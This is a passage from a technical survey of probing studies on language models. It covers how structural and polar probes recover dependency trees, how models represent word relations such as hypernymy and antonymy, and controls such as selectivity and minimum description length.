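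Plain distance fails for a word with three neighbours, such as *car* in *Maria sold her old car*, which has links to *sold*, *her* and *old*. Each neighbour should be at distance 1 from *car* and at distance 2 from the other two. *Car* must then lie halfway between *her* and *old*, so *old* is directly opposite *her*. By the same reasoning, *sold* is also directly opposite *her*. That puts *old* and *sold* at the same point, when they should be 2 apart. Squared distance works because the three neighbours can lie in perpendicular directions from *car*.

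A tree of $n$ words needs $n - 1$ perpendicular directions for an exact fit, so a space of 64 dimensions has room for a sentence of 65 words. Many more directions fit if they only have to be nearly perpendicular.

The construction does not determine which direction each link gets, so the model could use a different set of directions for every sentence and the distances would still be right.

### Adding direction and label through angles

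*The cat chased mice* and *mice chased the cat* have the same links between the same words, so distances alone can't distinguish them. Hewitt and Manning's second probe, which predicts depth, can't either, because *chased* is the root of both. The sentences differ in the labels on those links, since *cat* is the subject of the first and the object of the second.

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, proposed that the direction of a link encodes this. Their Polar Probe uses the same difference $B(h_i - h_j)$ as the structural probe. Its length still represents tree distance, but links of the same type should now point the same way, and links of different types should be perpendicular. Let $s_e$ be the difference between the two word vectors of link $e$. The probe adds a second loss, averaged over pairs of links:

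$$\left(\cos(Bs_e, Bs_{e'}) - \mathbb{1}[\text{same type}]\right)^2$$

The cosine is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones, and the last term is 1 if the links have the same type and 0 otherwise. To label a new link, the probe compares the link's direction with the average direction of each type and picks the type whose average is closest to parallel, whether it points in the same or the opposite direction. That orientation then determines which of the two words is the head.

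Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the probe on 11,827 sentences from the English Web Treebank, a hand-annotated collection of web text. Its annotations follow Universal Dependencies, a standard for drawing dependency trees in many languages. They tested BERT-large and two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral, and all three did best at layer 16. The probe correctly identified a link along with its type and direction for 70.2% of links in BERT-large, 62.9% in Llama 2 and 60.6% in Mistral, without lowering UUAS. It worked best with 128 dimensions, while Llama 2's own vectors have 4,096.

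Diego-Simón and colleagues also measured how often two links of the same type point in more similar directions than two links of different types, where 50% is chance. The Polar Probe reached 95%, the structural probe 74% and the model's raw vectors 80%. The raw vectors are a more informative comparison than the structural probe, whose training never used the labels. The researchers suggest the raw vectors score this high because words of the same part of speech cluster together, which makes most links from a noun to its *the*, for example, roughly parallel.

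Their other baseline, a Polar Probe on an untrained language model, scored 50%. This baseline is weak because an untrained model's word vectors are random too. Tenney and colleagues' probe had scored 80.2 on naming dependencies from trained word vectors without context, so much of the Polar Probe's success might come from word identity.

There is also less comparison between the two words than the geometry suggests. If $v$ is the direction for subjects, then

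$$v \cdot B(h_i - h_j) = v \cdot Bh_i - v \cdot Bh_j$$

The probe gives each word one number and subtracts one from the other. Because this score is additive, it can distinguish the two sentences about cats and mice only if the vector for *cat* already indicates whether the cat is a subject or an object. This agrees with Kuznetsov and Gurevych's finding that an additive probe can name most dependencies.

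The two losses also conflict. In *old red car*, both adjectives modify *car* in the same way. If their links had the same length and direction, *old* and *red* would be at the same point, at distance 0 instead of 2, and the spanning tree would wrongly link them. UUAS doesn't drop, presumably because the probe makes the links only roughly parallel or because such cases are too rare to lower it much.

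### Long links and distracting nouns

In *the chef who ran to the store was out of food*, *store* is next to *was*, but *chef* is the subject. A model that captures the sentence's structure should represent *chef* as close to *was*. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* illustrated this with four sentences that had more and more nouns between the subject and its verb, and BERT-large represented the two as close in all four.

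*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* found that this doesn't hold up well in a larger test. It applied the structural and Polar probes to layer 16 of the same three models that Diego-Simón and colleagues used, on natural web text and 80,000 generated sentences. Some generated sentences put adverbs between the subject and the verb, as in *the mouse quickly and silently moves*. At a distance of three words, accuracy on the link between subject and verb fell by about 40 percentage points, though the decline was slower for the Polar Probe.

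Distracting nouns caused further errors. In sentences like *the keys to the cabinet are big*, the Polar Probe tended to link the verb to both *keys* and *cabinet*. A tree has a fixed number of links, so each false link takes the place of a true one. Wrong parses outnumbered correct ones even with a single distracting noun, although BERT-large, which reads in both directions, did somewhat better. Errors were more common when the distracting noun matched the subject in number, and when the verb had the wrong form for its subject.

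Links deep in the tree were also harder for the probes to recover. In natural text, accuracy for links ten levels down was about the same as from the raw vectors. The predictability of the words hardly affected accuracy, which is mildly reassuring because a probe that relied on familiar word combinations should do worse on surprising ones. Overall, the probes also did much better than a baseline that used only word positions.

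It is unclear whether the distance effect comes from the models or the probes. Most links in the training data join adjacent words, so a probe can reduce its loss by learning that nearby words are usually linked. The language model may hold better information about long links than the probe extracts.

### Which relations the probe recovers

A single UUAS averages over very different relations. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, computed the score separately for 42 relations in the Penn Treebank. They applied 64-dimensional structural probes at many points in each of five models. The models' best overall UUAS ranged from 76.2 for ModernBERT to 81.5 for BERT-base. GPT-J, a left-to-right model with 6 billion parameters, reached 78.3, so newer or larger models don't necessarily do better on this measure.

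The probe was best at fixed phrases such as *as well as* and at the auxiliary in passives like *was eaten*. It was worst at links between clauses, such as *burned* to *forgot* in *the cookies burned because I forgot them*. Frequency doesn't explain the difference, since loosely joined clauses are about twice as common in the training data as the *there* of *there is*, but the probe recovers them far less often.

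Three properties of a relation predicted 74% of the variation in BERT-base's scores. The most important was the distance between the two words in the sentence. When a relation's typical distance was twice as long, its score was about 17 percentage points lower. Among relations with the same average distance, those with more varied distances scored higher, apparently because they include more short links.

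The third property was how varied the heads of the relation are. Vigneaux and colleagues measured it with a version of entropy that takes similarity into account:

$$H = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 \sum_y Z_{xy}\, p(y)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of links in which word $x$ is the head, and $Z_{xy}$ is the similarity between words $x$ and $y$, from 0 to 1. If all the heads are near-synonyms, the inner sum is close to 1 and $H$ is close to 0. If there are eight equally frequent heads with zero similarity to one another, $H$ is 3 bits. Each extra bit was associated with a drop of about 8 points, and the effect had the same sign in all five models.

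Vigneaux and colleagues interpret this as a limit on abstraction, since a grammatical rule should apply equally well to any head. That is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across 42 relations, and relations with varied heads may also be harder for other reasons.

They also probed a model trained on sentences with shuffled words. Its UUAS was at most 9.3, about what guessing would give, because a random tree over 21 words contains any particular link with probability 2/21. They conclude that the pattern depends on learning word order. But the score was this low even at the input layer, whereas Hewitt and Manning got 26.8 from ELMo's context-free vectors. A model trained on shuffled text should still learn something about word classes, so the lack of word order may not be the only reason for the low score.

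### Whether small phrases come first

The probe can also show at which layer each part of the tree appears. *Derivational Probing* (2025) combined the probe with the expected layer, the measure from the pipeline debate that averages the layers at which a score improves. The paper separated links between the main verb and its direct modifiers from links inside smaller phrases, such as the subject. It used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia.

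In BERT-base and BERT-large, links inside phrases had lower expected layers than links to the main verb. *Derivational Probing* describes this as bottom-up construction, in which BERT first builds phrases and then joins them. In GPT-2, the two kinds of link appeared at about the same layers.

Small phrases may seem to come first simply because their links are short. Links to the main verb tend to be longer than links inside a phrase, and Vigneaux and colleagues found that deeper layers are better at long links. Slobodkin and colleagues had raised the same objection to the pipeline claim. Ruling out this explanation would require comparing links of equal length.

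*Derivational Probing* also tested whether a model's behaviour depends on the layer at which sentence structure appears. In sentences like *the senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes*, the model should predict *avoid* rather than *avoids*. When BERT-base failed, the links to the main verb had appeared in unusually early layers, and when BERT-large failed, in unusually late ones. The study suggests that there is an optimal layer for building the overall structure. The evidence is weak, because BERT-base failed on only 16 of 1,000 sentences and BERT-large on 17, and the links appeared early in one model's failures but late in the other's.

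### Structure that the training trees leave out

If two pairs of words are equally far apart in the tree but the probe consistently gives them different distances, something other than tree distance must be affecting the vectors. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, whose results on nested phases came up in the last section, made systematic use of this. It built 1,000 sets of three questions, such as:

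- *What did she see him eat?*
- *What did she expect him to eat?*
- *What did she think he ate?*

In the intended parse of *see him eat*, *think he ate* and *expect him to eat*, the pronoun is one link from *eat* or *ate*. But the probes predicted a shorter distance in *think he ate* than in *see him eat*, and a longer one in *expect him to eat*. This was true of all 13 models, at most of their layers. The differences were roughly 0.1 to 0.3, which is small compared with a typical predicted distance of 2 to 3.

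The extra word *to* could explain the longer distance but not the shorter one. The choice of outer verb doesn't explain the whole pattern either, because *expect he ate* still gave a shorter distance than *expect him to eat* in every model. Phase theory can account for the pattern if we assume that words inside the same completed clause have vectors that are closer together. That assumption isn't part of the theory, which is about grammatical operations and doesn't predict distances between vectors.

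The study also replaced the model's internal vector for the outer verb while leaving the words of the sentence unchanged. Under the phase account, replacing the vector for *expect* with the one for *think*, for example, should bring the inner subject and verb closer together and move the question word *what* further from the inner subject. The opposite swap should do the reverse. All four predictions held in 8 of the 13 models, and at least one of the two swaps worked as predicted in 11.

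Part of this may just reflect an annotation convention. The probes learned from trees in the style of Universal Dependencies, whose guidelines treat *him* in *expect him to eat* as the object of *expect*, two links from *eat*. The study acknowledges that such an analysis would increase the distance, and used an automatic parser to check that the distance was constant. But the parser has its own annotation scheme. The study holds that the two schemes agree on the links that matter, which doesn't seem right for this construction. The swap doesn't settle the question, since a vector for *expect* could also make *him* look more like an object. But the convention can't explain the results for *what*, because it would put *what* further from the inner subject in the *expect* question than in the *think* question, and the probes found the opposite.

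### How the training task affects syntax

All the models so far learned by predicting words. *Seeing Syntax* (Dumpala, Arps and colleagues, 2024) compared text-only models with models that learn from images and captions. CLIP has a text encoder and an image encoder, and learns only to match each caption as a whole with its image. FLAVA learns to do this and to fill in missing words. The text-only models were RoBERTa, which learns to fill in missing words, and MiniLM, which learns to imitate a model that learned that way.

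The probe was a variant of Hewitt and Manning's with an added classifier that predicts each word's label. The table gives UUAS on the English Web Treebank. These scores aren't directly comparable with those above, because the text is different and the probe uses plain distance rather than squared distance.

| Text encoder | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 55.1 | 75.3 | 65.7 |
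| MiniLM | 54.7 | 79.1 | 72.5 |
| FLAVA | 53.1 | 71.6 | 59.9 |
| CLIP | 53.9 | 38.9 | 29.8 |

The four encoders start out nearly equal. Three gain about 20 points by layer 6, but CLIP loses 15 and keeps falling, so its last layer predicts the tree less accurately than its input does. Matching a caption such as *a cat chases a dog* to its image mostly requires the right animals and action, so encoding which words belong together would do little to help CLIP.

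CLIP's representations still contain a good deal of information about individual words. At layer 6, the probe labelled 95% of words like *the* correctly but attached only 18% of them to the right noun, compared with 84% for RoBERTa. This is an extreme example of the difference between arc classification and arc prediction.

Dumpala and colleagues conclude that the training task matters more than the size of the model or the amount of data. This is clearly right for CLIP's last layer, where versions with up to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on up to 5 billion image-caption pairs, all scored between 26 and 31. It is less clear for the middle layers, where training a model of the same size on five times as much data raised UUAS from 38.9 to 45.7.

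CLIP and RoBERTa also differ in their training text, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the task. A better comparison uses MiniLM and RoBERTa-large, each with and without further training to produce one vector for the meaning of a whole sentence. In the last layer, this training cut UUAS from 72.5 to 38.9 for MiniLM and from 60.7 to 35.4 for RoBERTa-large. In the middle layers, UUAS fell by at most 9 points. The models still computed most of the tree in their middle layers, but little of it remained in the last layer, which the new task trained most directly.

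## Word pairs out of context: synonyms, opposites and categories

Some relations between words, unlike the links in a parse tree, do not depend on a particular sentence. A dog is an animal, so linguists call *animal* a hypernym of *dog*, and *dog* a hyponym of *animal*. Other relations of this kind include synonymy (*happy*, *joyful*), antonymy (*happy*, *sad*) and the relation of part to whole (*wheel*, *car*). WordNet, a hand-built database of about 117,000 concepts, lists many of them, so labels are easy to get. Good negative examples are harder to find, because a few category words such as *animal* occur in many of the true pairs.

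### Relations as constant differences

The best-known idea about these relations needs no trained probe. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues, who had developed Word2Vec, proposed that a relation is a constant difference between word vectors. If *Paris* minus *France* equals *Beijing* minus *China*, then

$$\text{China} + (\text{Paris} - \text{France}) \approx \text{Beijing}$$

The usual test computes the left side and checks whether the closest word vector is the right answer.

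Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, found that in 93% of cases the closest vector was the one the calculation had started from, *China* in this example. Most studies hide this by excluding the three input words from the possible answers. A method can then do well just by picking a similar word. For plurals, ignoring the difference and returning the nearest neighbour of a word such as *banana* or *dog* was right 70% of the time. Even subtracting the difference instead of adding it was right 45% of the time.

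The differences might still be parallel, even if this test measures them badly. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, measured this directly by testing whether correct pairs are more parallel than shuffled ones. They needed the comparison because country names lie in one region of the space and capitals in another, so even the step from *France* to *Beijing* is roughly parallel to the step from *China* to *Paris*. On their scale, where 0.5 means no difference and 1 means perfect separation, Word2Vec scored 0.85 for inflections such as plurals, 0.68 for words formed with prefixes and suffixes, 0.56 for facts such as capitals, and 0.54 for the group that includes synonyms and antonyms.

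A constant difference $r$ suits these relations badly. If *dog* + $r$ = *animal* and *cat* + $r$ = *animal*, then *dog* and *cat* must have the same vector. For a symmetric relation, *happy* + $r$ = *sad* and *sad* + $r$ = *happy*, so $r$ must be zero and the two opposites must have the same vector. Real vectors only have to satisfy these equations approximately, but accuracy still suffers. Many cities belong to the same state, and Linzen found that accuracy on pairs like *Chicago* and *Illinois* was 69% when finding the state from the city, but 17% when finding the city from the state.

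### Learning the category and ignoring the other word

A trained classifier is more flexible than a constant difference, and this creates a different problem. Suppose a test for hypernymy contains four pairs, and a probe has learned to accept any pair whose second word is *animal* or *fruit*:

| Pair | Correct answer | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|
| dog, animal | yes | yes |
| apple, fruit | yes | yes |
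| dog, spoon | no | no |
| apple, chair | no | no |

The probe scores 100% without using the first word. Swapping the second words of the two true pairs reveals this, because the probe accepts both *(dog, fruit)* and *(apple, animal)* and so scores 50% on the true and swapped pairs together. Reversing the true pairs doesn't reveal it, because the probe correctly rejects *(animal, dog)*.

Levy and colleagues' ratio of 0.935, from the first section, came from this kind of test. A classifier that ignored whether the two words matched would have a ratio of about 1. Similarly, classifiers that received only the second word's vector did about as well as those that received both.

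Part of the problem is that the classifier memorises particular words from training, which Levy and colleagues called lexical memorisation. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) gives the example of a classifier that is trained on *dog*, *cat* and *cow* paired with *animal*, and then accepts anything paired with *animal*. To prevent this, Levy and colleagues used a lexical split, which puts each word in either the training set or the test set, but not both. Scores fell because the classifiers could no longer rely on familiar words.

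Cao and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment on BERT by Ravichander and colleagues. The probe scored above 90% when only the category word was absent from the training data, but below 60%, not far from chance, when both words were absent. It is therefore not enough to keep only the category words separate between the training and test data.

If a lexical split assigns 70% of the words to training at random, about 42% of pairs have one word on each side, and the experimenter has to discard them. The split also only partly prevents a probe from judging a pair by one word alone. Even if *vehicle* is absent from training, a probe can still identify it as a likely category without using the other word in the pair, provided its vector resembles those of other category words.

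Recombined pairs address that problem. *Nine Features in a Random Forest to Learn Taxonomical Semantic Relations* (2016) tested a classifier on 3,200 of them, and it accepted up to 100% of those whose words had appeared in true training pairs. The study then added recombined pairs to the training data as negative examples. Overall accuracy fell from 90.7% to 84%, but the classifier accepted only 576 of 6,400 unrelated pairs. Even if all 576 were recombined pairs, the error rate on recombined pairs would be 18%.

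Models that predict a degree instead of a yes or no have the same fault. *HyperLex* (2016), which collects human ratings of how far one thing is a type of another, reports that trained models gave high scores to *(plant, animal)*.

### WordNet categories in nine language models

In *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models*, Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto (2021) designed their negative examples with this fault in mind. They took a concept such as *poodle*, one of its direct or indirect categories, such as *animal*, and an unrelated concept, such as *hammer*. These form six ordered pairs, of which only *(poodle, animal)* is a true example. The negatives include the reversed pair *(animal, poodle)* and *(hammer, animal)*, which a probe that detects only typical categories would wrongly accept. Training and test data shared no concepts. Where possible, each concept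 appeared equally often as the category and as the member.

They took each word's vector from a sentence in WordNet's definitions, joined the vectors from all layers, and trained a probe with one hidden layer. The probe reached an F1 of 0.77 with Word2Vec, 0.79 with GloVe, 0.82 with BERT-large and 0.84 with RoBERTa-base, the best model. The fixed word vectors, Word2Vec and GloVe, therefore already contained most of the information the probe could read.

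How much do these scores owe to comparing the two meanings? Consider a rule that only judges which word is more general and accepts the pair if it is the second one. The rule accepts *(poodle, animal)* and rejects the reverse. For each unrelated pair of concepts it accepts one order and rejects the other, so it wrongly accepts two of the five negatives. With true and false examples weighted equally, as in Aspillaga and colleagues' training, its F1 is

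$$\frac{2 \times 1}{2 \times 1 + 0.4} \approx 0.83$$

This is about as good as the best models, although the rule doesn't test whether a poodle is an animal. The probe apparently also uses some similarity between the words. If it used only the rule, distant pairs such as *chihuahua* and *entity* should be easiest, since they differ most in generality, but Aspillaga and colleagues found close pairs such as *chihuahua* and *dog* considerably easier.

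The main control replaced the models' vectors with random ones, which brought accuracy down to about 50%. This rules out a leak between training and test data but little else, because a random vector for an unseen word contains no information and almost any probe would have failed. The control can't show whether the real vectors encode the relation between two words or only how general each word is.

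They also tried to rebuild part of WordNet from the probe's answers, using 46 concepts the probe had not seen. BERT's tree came closest to the correct one but was still 49 edits away, compared with 59 for Word2Vec's. The models captured the main categories but missed finer relations.

Linear tests in the style of the structural probe failed to recover WordNet's structure, and Aspillaga and colleagues concluded that the models encode it in nonlinear form. That doesn't follow, at least for their pairwise task, because a distance is the same in both orders and so can't separate *(poodle, animal)* from *(animal, poodle)* however the model stores them. Cao and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Limisiewicz and Mareček in which a linear probe predicted both depth and distance in WordNet from about twenty dimensions of BERT's vectors, though the result held only for words in the same sentence.

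### Opposites are easier to read than synonyms

Five years later, Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, compared four relations in three models. They put 1,000 WordNet pairs for each relation, and 1,000 unrelated pairs, into neutral sentences such as "The word A relates to B". A linear probe then classified each pair into one of the five classes, with a chance accuracy of 20%. The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent at the best layer for each class.

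| Relation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 68 | 73 | 98 |
| Hyponymy | 58 | 64 | 84 |
| Hypernymy | 54 | 56 | 75 |
| Synonymy | 49 | 54 | 74 |
| Unrelated | 55 | 68 | 93 |

All four relations can be read out linearly, much better in the largest model, and their order of difficulty is the same in all three models. Plain similarity between word vectors, by contrast, hardly separated synonyms from antonyms, which is unsurprising because antonyms such as *happy* and *sad* occur in much the same contexts.

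This probe differs from the others in this section because it reads one vector, the average over every token in the sentence. For a linear probe with weights $w$ and token vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$,

$$w \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w \cdot h_i$$

so the probe gives each token a score and adds them up. It can't compare the two words itself. Either the model has already compared them, by using attention to bring information about the first word into later vectors, or the probe is relying on clues from single words.

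The controls exclude some of those clues. No word appeared in both training and test data, so the probe could not have memorised particular words. But the negatives were random pairs rather than recombined true pairs. Antonyms may also be easy to identify for reasons mostly unrelated to opposition. Many have a prefix such as *un-*, and WordNet gives adjectives antonyms but no hypernyms, so recognising an adjective rules out hypernymy.

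Diera and Scherp tested whether the probe tracked the direction of a relation by swapping the two words and changing the correct label to match. On Llama, accuracy fell from 88% to 81% for hypernymy and from 89% to 65% for hyponymy, while it stayed at 91% for unrelated pairs. They infer that models represent the hierarchy asymmetrically. Alternatively, the probe may have partly learned which words were typical of each set, since the hypernym and hyponym pairs were sampled separately. When the words were put in a new sentence, the probe's accuracy fell by 25 points on average across layers, but by much less in the best layers.

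As a further check, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a vector using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They copied the 256 features with the most weight in the probe into unrelated pairs. On Llama, this raised the share of pairs that the probe assigned to the chosen relation by 66 to 79 percentage points. Copying random features had less than a tenth of the effect. A large effect on the probe is unsurprising, though, because the features were chosen for their weight in it, and the experiment didn't measure any effect on the words Llama produces.

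Other evidence also suggests that synonyms are difficult. Cao and colleagues describe a 2021 test by Garcia that placed *coach*, *bus* and *bicycle* in the same sentence about going to the airport. In fewer than half of the cases, BERT's vector for a word was closer to its synonym's vector than to that of the word with a different meaning, and fixed word vectors did better.

The evidence on antonyms is mixed. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) tested models with fill-in-the-blank prompts and no trained probe. The models did worse than people on all six relations, with antonymy the outlier. But the same group later used probes that read the two words' vectors separately, and found directed relations such as hypernymy clearer than symmetric ones, which include antonymy. The disagreement may arise because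 Diera and Scherp's sentences let the model compare the words before the probe read anything.

### When a perfect linear fit means little

Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, set a stricter condition for a relation to count as linear. There must be two matrices $L$ and $R$ such that

$$Lx + Ry = 0$$

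for related words and for no others. To measure how nearly this holds, they minimised the average squared length of $Lx + Ry$ over related pairs while keeping it at 1 or more for every unrelated pair. An error of 0 is a perfect fit. They tested 40 relations in GloVe, RoBERTa and ModernBERT, and used all the wrong combinations of the same words as negatives, which is exactly what the four-pair example calls for.

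In all three models, the error was 0 for inflections and for words formed with prefixes and suffixes. It was about 0.46 for facts such as capitals, and between 0.81 and 0.92 for the group with synonyms and antonyms. Part-whole pairs had errors above 1, among the highest, while the error for simple opposites was about 0.33. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues conclude that the models encode one-to-one relations more linearly than relations in which a word has many partners.

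The method would produce much of this pattern with almost any vectors. Two GloVe vectors joined end to end have 600 numbers, and no relation based on prefixes and suffixes had more than 202 true pairs, so at least 398 directions are perpendicular to every true pair. A map that uses only those directions sends every true pair to exactly zero, while a wrong combination almost always has some length along them and so does not go to zero. Random vectors would fit just as well. The study assigned random vectors to words missing from GloVe's vocabulary, and the error was still 0.

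Relations with many partners fail for an equally general reason. *Wheel* and *engine* are both parts of a car, and *wheel* is also part of a bicycle. Joining the vectors gives

$$[\text{engine}, \text{car}] - [\text{wheel}, \text{car}] + [\text{wheel}, \text{bicycle}] = [\text{engine}, \text{bicycle}]$$

A linear map that sends the three true pairs to zero must also send *(engine, bicycle)* to zero, although a bicycle has no engine. This limit on additive probes, described in the first section, holds for any choice of word vectors. The errors therefore depend more on how each relation pairs up its words than on the models. Testing on held-out pairs and comparing with random vectors would have separated these two influences.

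A narrower test of part-whole pairs also found little sign of a general linear form. According to Cao and colleagues, Proietti and Lenci used about 1,000 pairs in a 2025 study to search Llama 2 for a single direction from part to whole. They found a direction only within particular categories, such as vehicles and mammals.

### Matching patterns without a shared direction

Two groups of words might be organised alike even if no common direction links them. Cowley, Lau and colleagues tested this in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026), using analogies between distant subjects, such as states of water and temperatures in degrees Celsius. They computed a vector for each concept by subtracting the model's average vector on texts without the concept from its average on texts that express it, which required no trained probe.

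They then computed "moves" within each subject. The move from *icy water* to *boiling water* corresponds to the move from 1 °C to 100 °C. They measured how similar each move was to every other move in the same subject, and checked whether these similarities ranked in the same order in both subjects. The water vectors and temperature vectors don't need to point in the same direction for this comparison.

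In layer 10 of the small model Gemma 2 2B, the rank correlation was 0.62. Moves that share an endpoint resemble each other, so even randomly matched words should give a correlation above zero. When Cowley and colleagues shuffled which water word went with which temperature, the correlation averaged 0.31 and exceeded 0.41 only 5% of the time. Corresponding moves were almost perpendicular, with a mean cosine of 0.07, so looking for a constant difference of the kind Mikolov proposed would have missed the relation.

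They found similar agreement for three metaphors: importance as size, argument as war, and ideas as food. The training texts used each word only in its literal sense, so *attack* always meant an armed attack. The results for temperature and the metaphors also held in two models with 32 billion parameters. The evidence is weakest for the food metaphor, because its result in Gemma's layer 10 was no longer significant after they removed a single pair with a weak vector. Comparisons between professions, which match *doctor* and *patient* with *lawyer* and *client*, beat the shuffled baseline in only 2 of 10 cases.

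Shuffling shows that the correct matching is better than a random one, but the model may not need to connect the two subjects to produce this result. Temperatures and sizes both form ordered scales. If a model arranges every ordered scale along a similar curve, *tiny* to *colossal* would match *trivial* to *momentous*, but it might match 1 °C to 100 °C nearly as well. Comparing unrelated scales would test this. The explanation works less well for argument and war, whose words don't form a scale.

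## What a successful probe shows about the model

From 2019 on, language researchers disagreed about how to tell whether a model has made a relation easy to read or the probe has computed it from simpler information. They also began to ask whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, John Hewitt and Percy Liang measured how much a probe can learn by memorising. They trained it on labels that have nothing to do with grammar. For dependency links, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of three rules at random:

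- always link to yourself
- always link to the first word of the sentence
- always link to the last word

A word keeps its rule in every sentence. Suppose *old* was randomly assigned the third rule and *sold* the second. In *Maria sold her old car*, the correct head of *old* is *car* and that of *sold* is *Maria*. Nothing about English predicts these rules, so the probe has to memorise them word by word and can only guess for words it never saw in training.

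The control still needs a probe that compares two words. An additive probe would pick the same head for every word in the sentence, because the modifier's own score is the same for all candidate heads.

Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. These are the results for the first layer of ELMo with default settings:

| Probe | Real links | Random rules | Selectivity |
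|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The probes with hidden layers find more of the real links, but they learn random rules about equally well. Hewitt and Liang therefore advise caution about these probes' extra accuracy. Dropout, which randomly blanks out inputs during training, raised the bilinear probe's selectivity to 16.7 and hardly helped the others. (The paper's text gives 16.7 as the default figure, but its table shows 6.6.) A penalty on large weights raised the selectivity of the probe with one hidden layer to 6.2 but lowered its accuracy on real links by about two points.

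Selectivity can also change a comparison between models. The bilinear probe found 84.5% of real links on ELMo's second layer and 79.9% on an untrained network, but selectivity was 6.2 for the ELMo layer and −4.3 for the untrained network. Word identity is apparently easier to read from the untrained network, so the probe's score there probably depends more on memorising words.

Even when selectivity is near zero, part of the score on real links may come from something other than memorising. The control has only three possible answers per word, while a real head can be anywhere in the sentence, so the two accuracies aren't quite comparable. The control also tests for only one shortcut. Its rules depend on the modifier alone, so it can't detect a probe that has memorised that *old* and *car* go together, or one that has learned to link neighbours. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026),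 a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property", but that is too strong if the probe could have used another shortcut.

A control is better when it is built around the shortcut that seems most likely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used such a control for states taken from a model's written-out reasoning. Its probes predicted which states would work when copied into another run. Early states worked more often than late ones, so a probe could have relied on position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis beat it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled whole sequences of labels between inputs. Its control probes stayed at the accuracy available from position alone, while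 nearly all the real probes came close to 100%.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions a more basic assumption, that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. It queries the language model through a trained prompt instead of a separate classifier. This method scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests suggested otherwise. The representations help with the control task because they encode the identity of each word. A high control score therefore reflects both how well the probe memorises and how easily it can recognise words.

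### Charging the probe for its effort

Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a different measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. It is the fewest bits one person would need to send the labels to another if both already had the model's vectors. If a probe gives the correct label a probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a label given probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one given probability 1 takes none.

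The receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the total also has to account for learning it. In what Voita and Titov call the online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both people train the same probe on all the labels sent so far, and the sender uses it to encode the next block.

Take 16 word pairs, each either linked or not. Without a probe, the labels cost 16 bits. Now compare two sets of representations, A and B:

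| Labels sent | A: probability of correct label | A: bits | B: probability of correct label | B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 5–8 | 0.71 | 2 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 9–16 | 0.84 | 2 | 0.84 | 2 |
| Total | | 8 | | 10 |

The probe ends up equally good on both. But on A it had already learned something from four examples, and on B it needed eight, so B has the longer code. With $K$ possible labels, $B$ blocks and $m$ labels in the first block, the total length in bits is

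$$L = m \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{B} \; \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{block } j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(e)}$$

where $q_{j-1}(e)$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label of example $e$ after training on the first $j-1$ blocks.

The other version, the variational code, sends the probe's weights directly and adds the number of bits they take to the number needed for the labels. Weights that can be imprecise without harming the predictions take fewer bits, so the method favours simple probes.

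Voita and Titov tested these codes on part-of-speech tags and found cases where accuracy was misleading. On ELMo's context-free layer, a large probe scored 96.3% on random tags and 93.7% on real ones. The online code took 302,000 bits for the random tags and 173,000 for the real ones. They repeated this with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. They did not run this control with random labels for dependency links.

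A later study repeated Tenney and colleagues' comparison of trained and partly random ELMo on pairwise tasks. For naming dependencies, the trained first layer scored 94.0% and the random one 90.3%. The gap looks larger in description length, at 74,000 bits against 106,000. But relative to context-free vectors, which needed 175,000 bits, the random network achieved 68% of the trained network's reduction in description length and 72% of its gain in accuracy. On this task, description length therefore makes the random network look only slightly worse than accuracy does.

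The two codes don't always give the same ranking either. For coreference, the online code was longer for the random network than for context-free vectors (65,000 bits against 60,000), while the variational code was shorter (54,500 against 57,400). Voita and Titov say that both codes favour the random network over context-free vectors, but for coreference only the variational code does.

Description length also combines a probe's accuracy with its complexity, which a researcher may want to keep separate. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues for treating the two as a trade-off, since a researcher who looks at only one can easily game it.

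### No more syntax than the sentence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, went further and questioned the preference for small probes altogether. Let $T$ be a grammatical label and $R$ a representation. The information that $R$ gives about $T$ is

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

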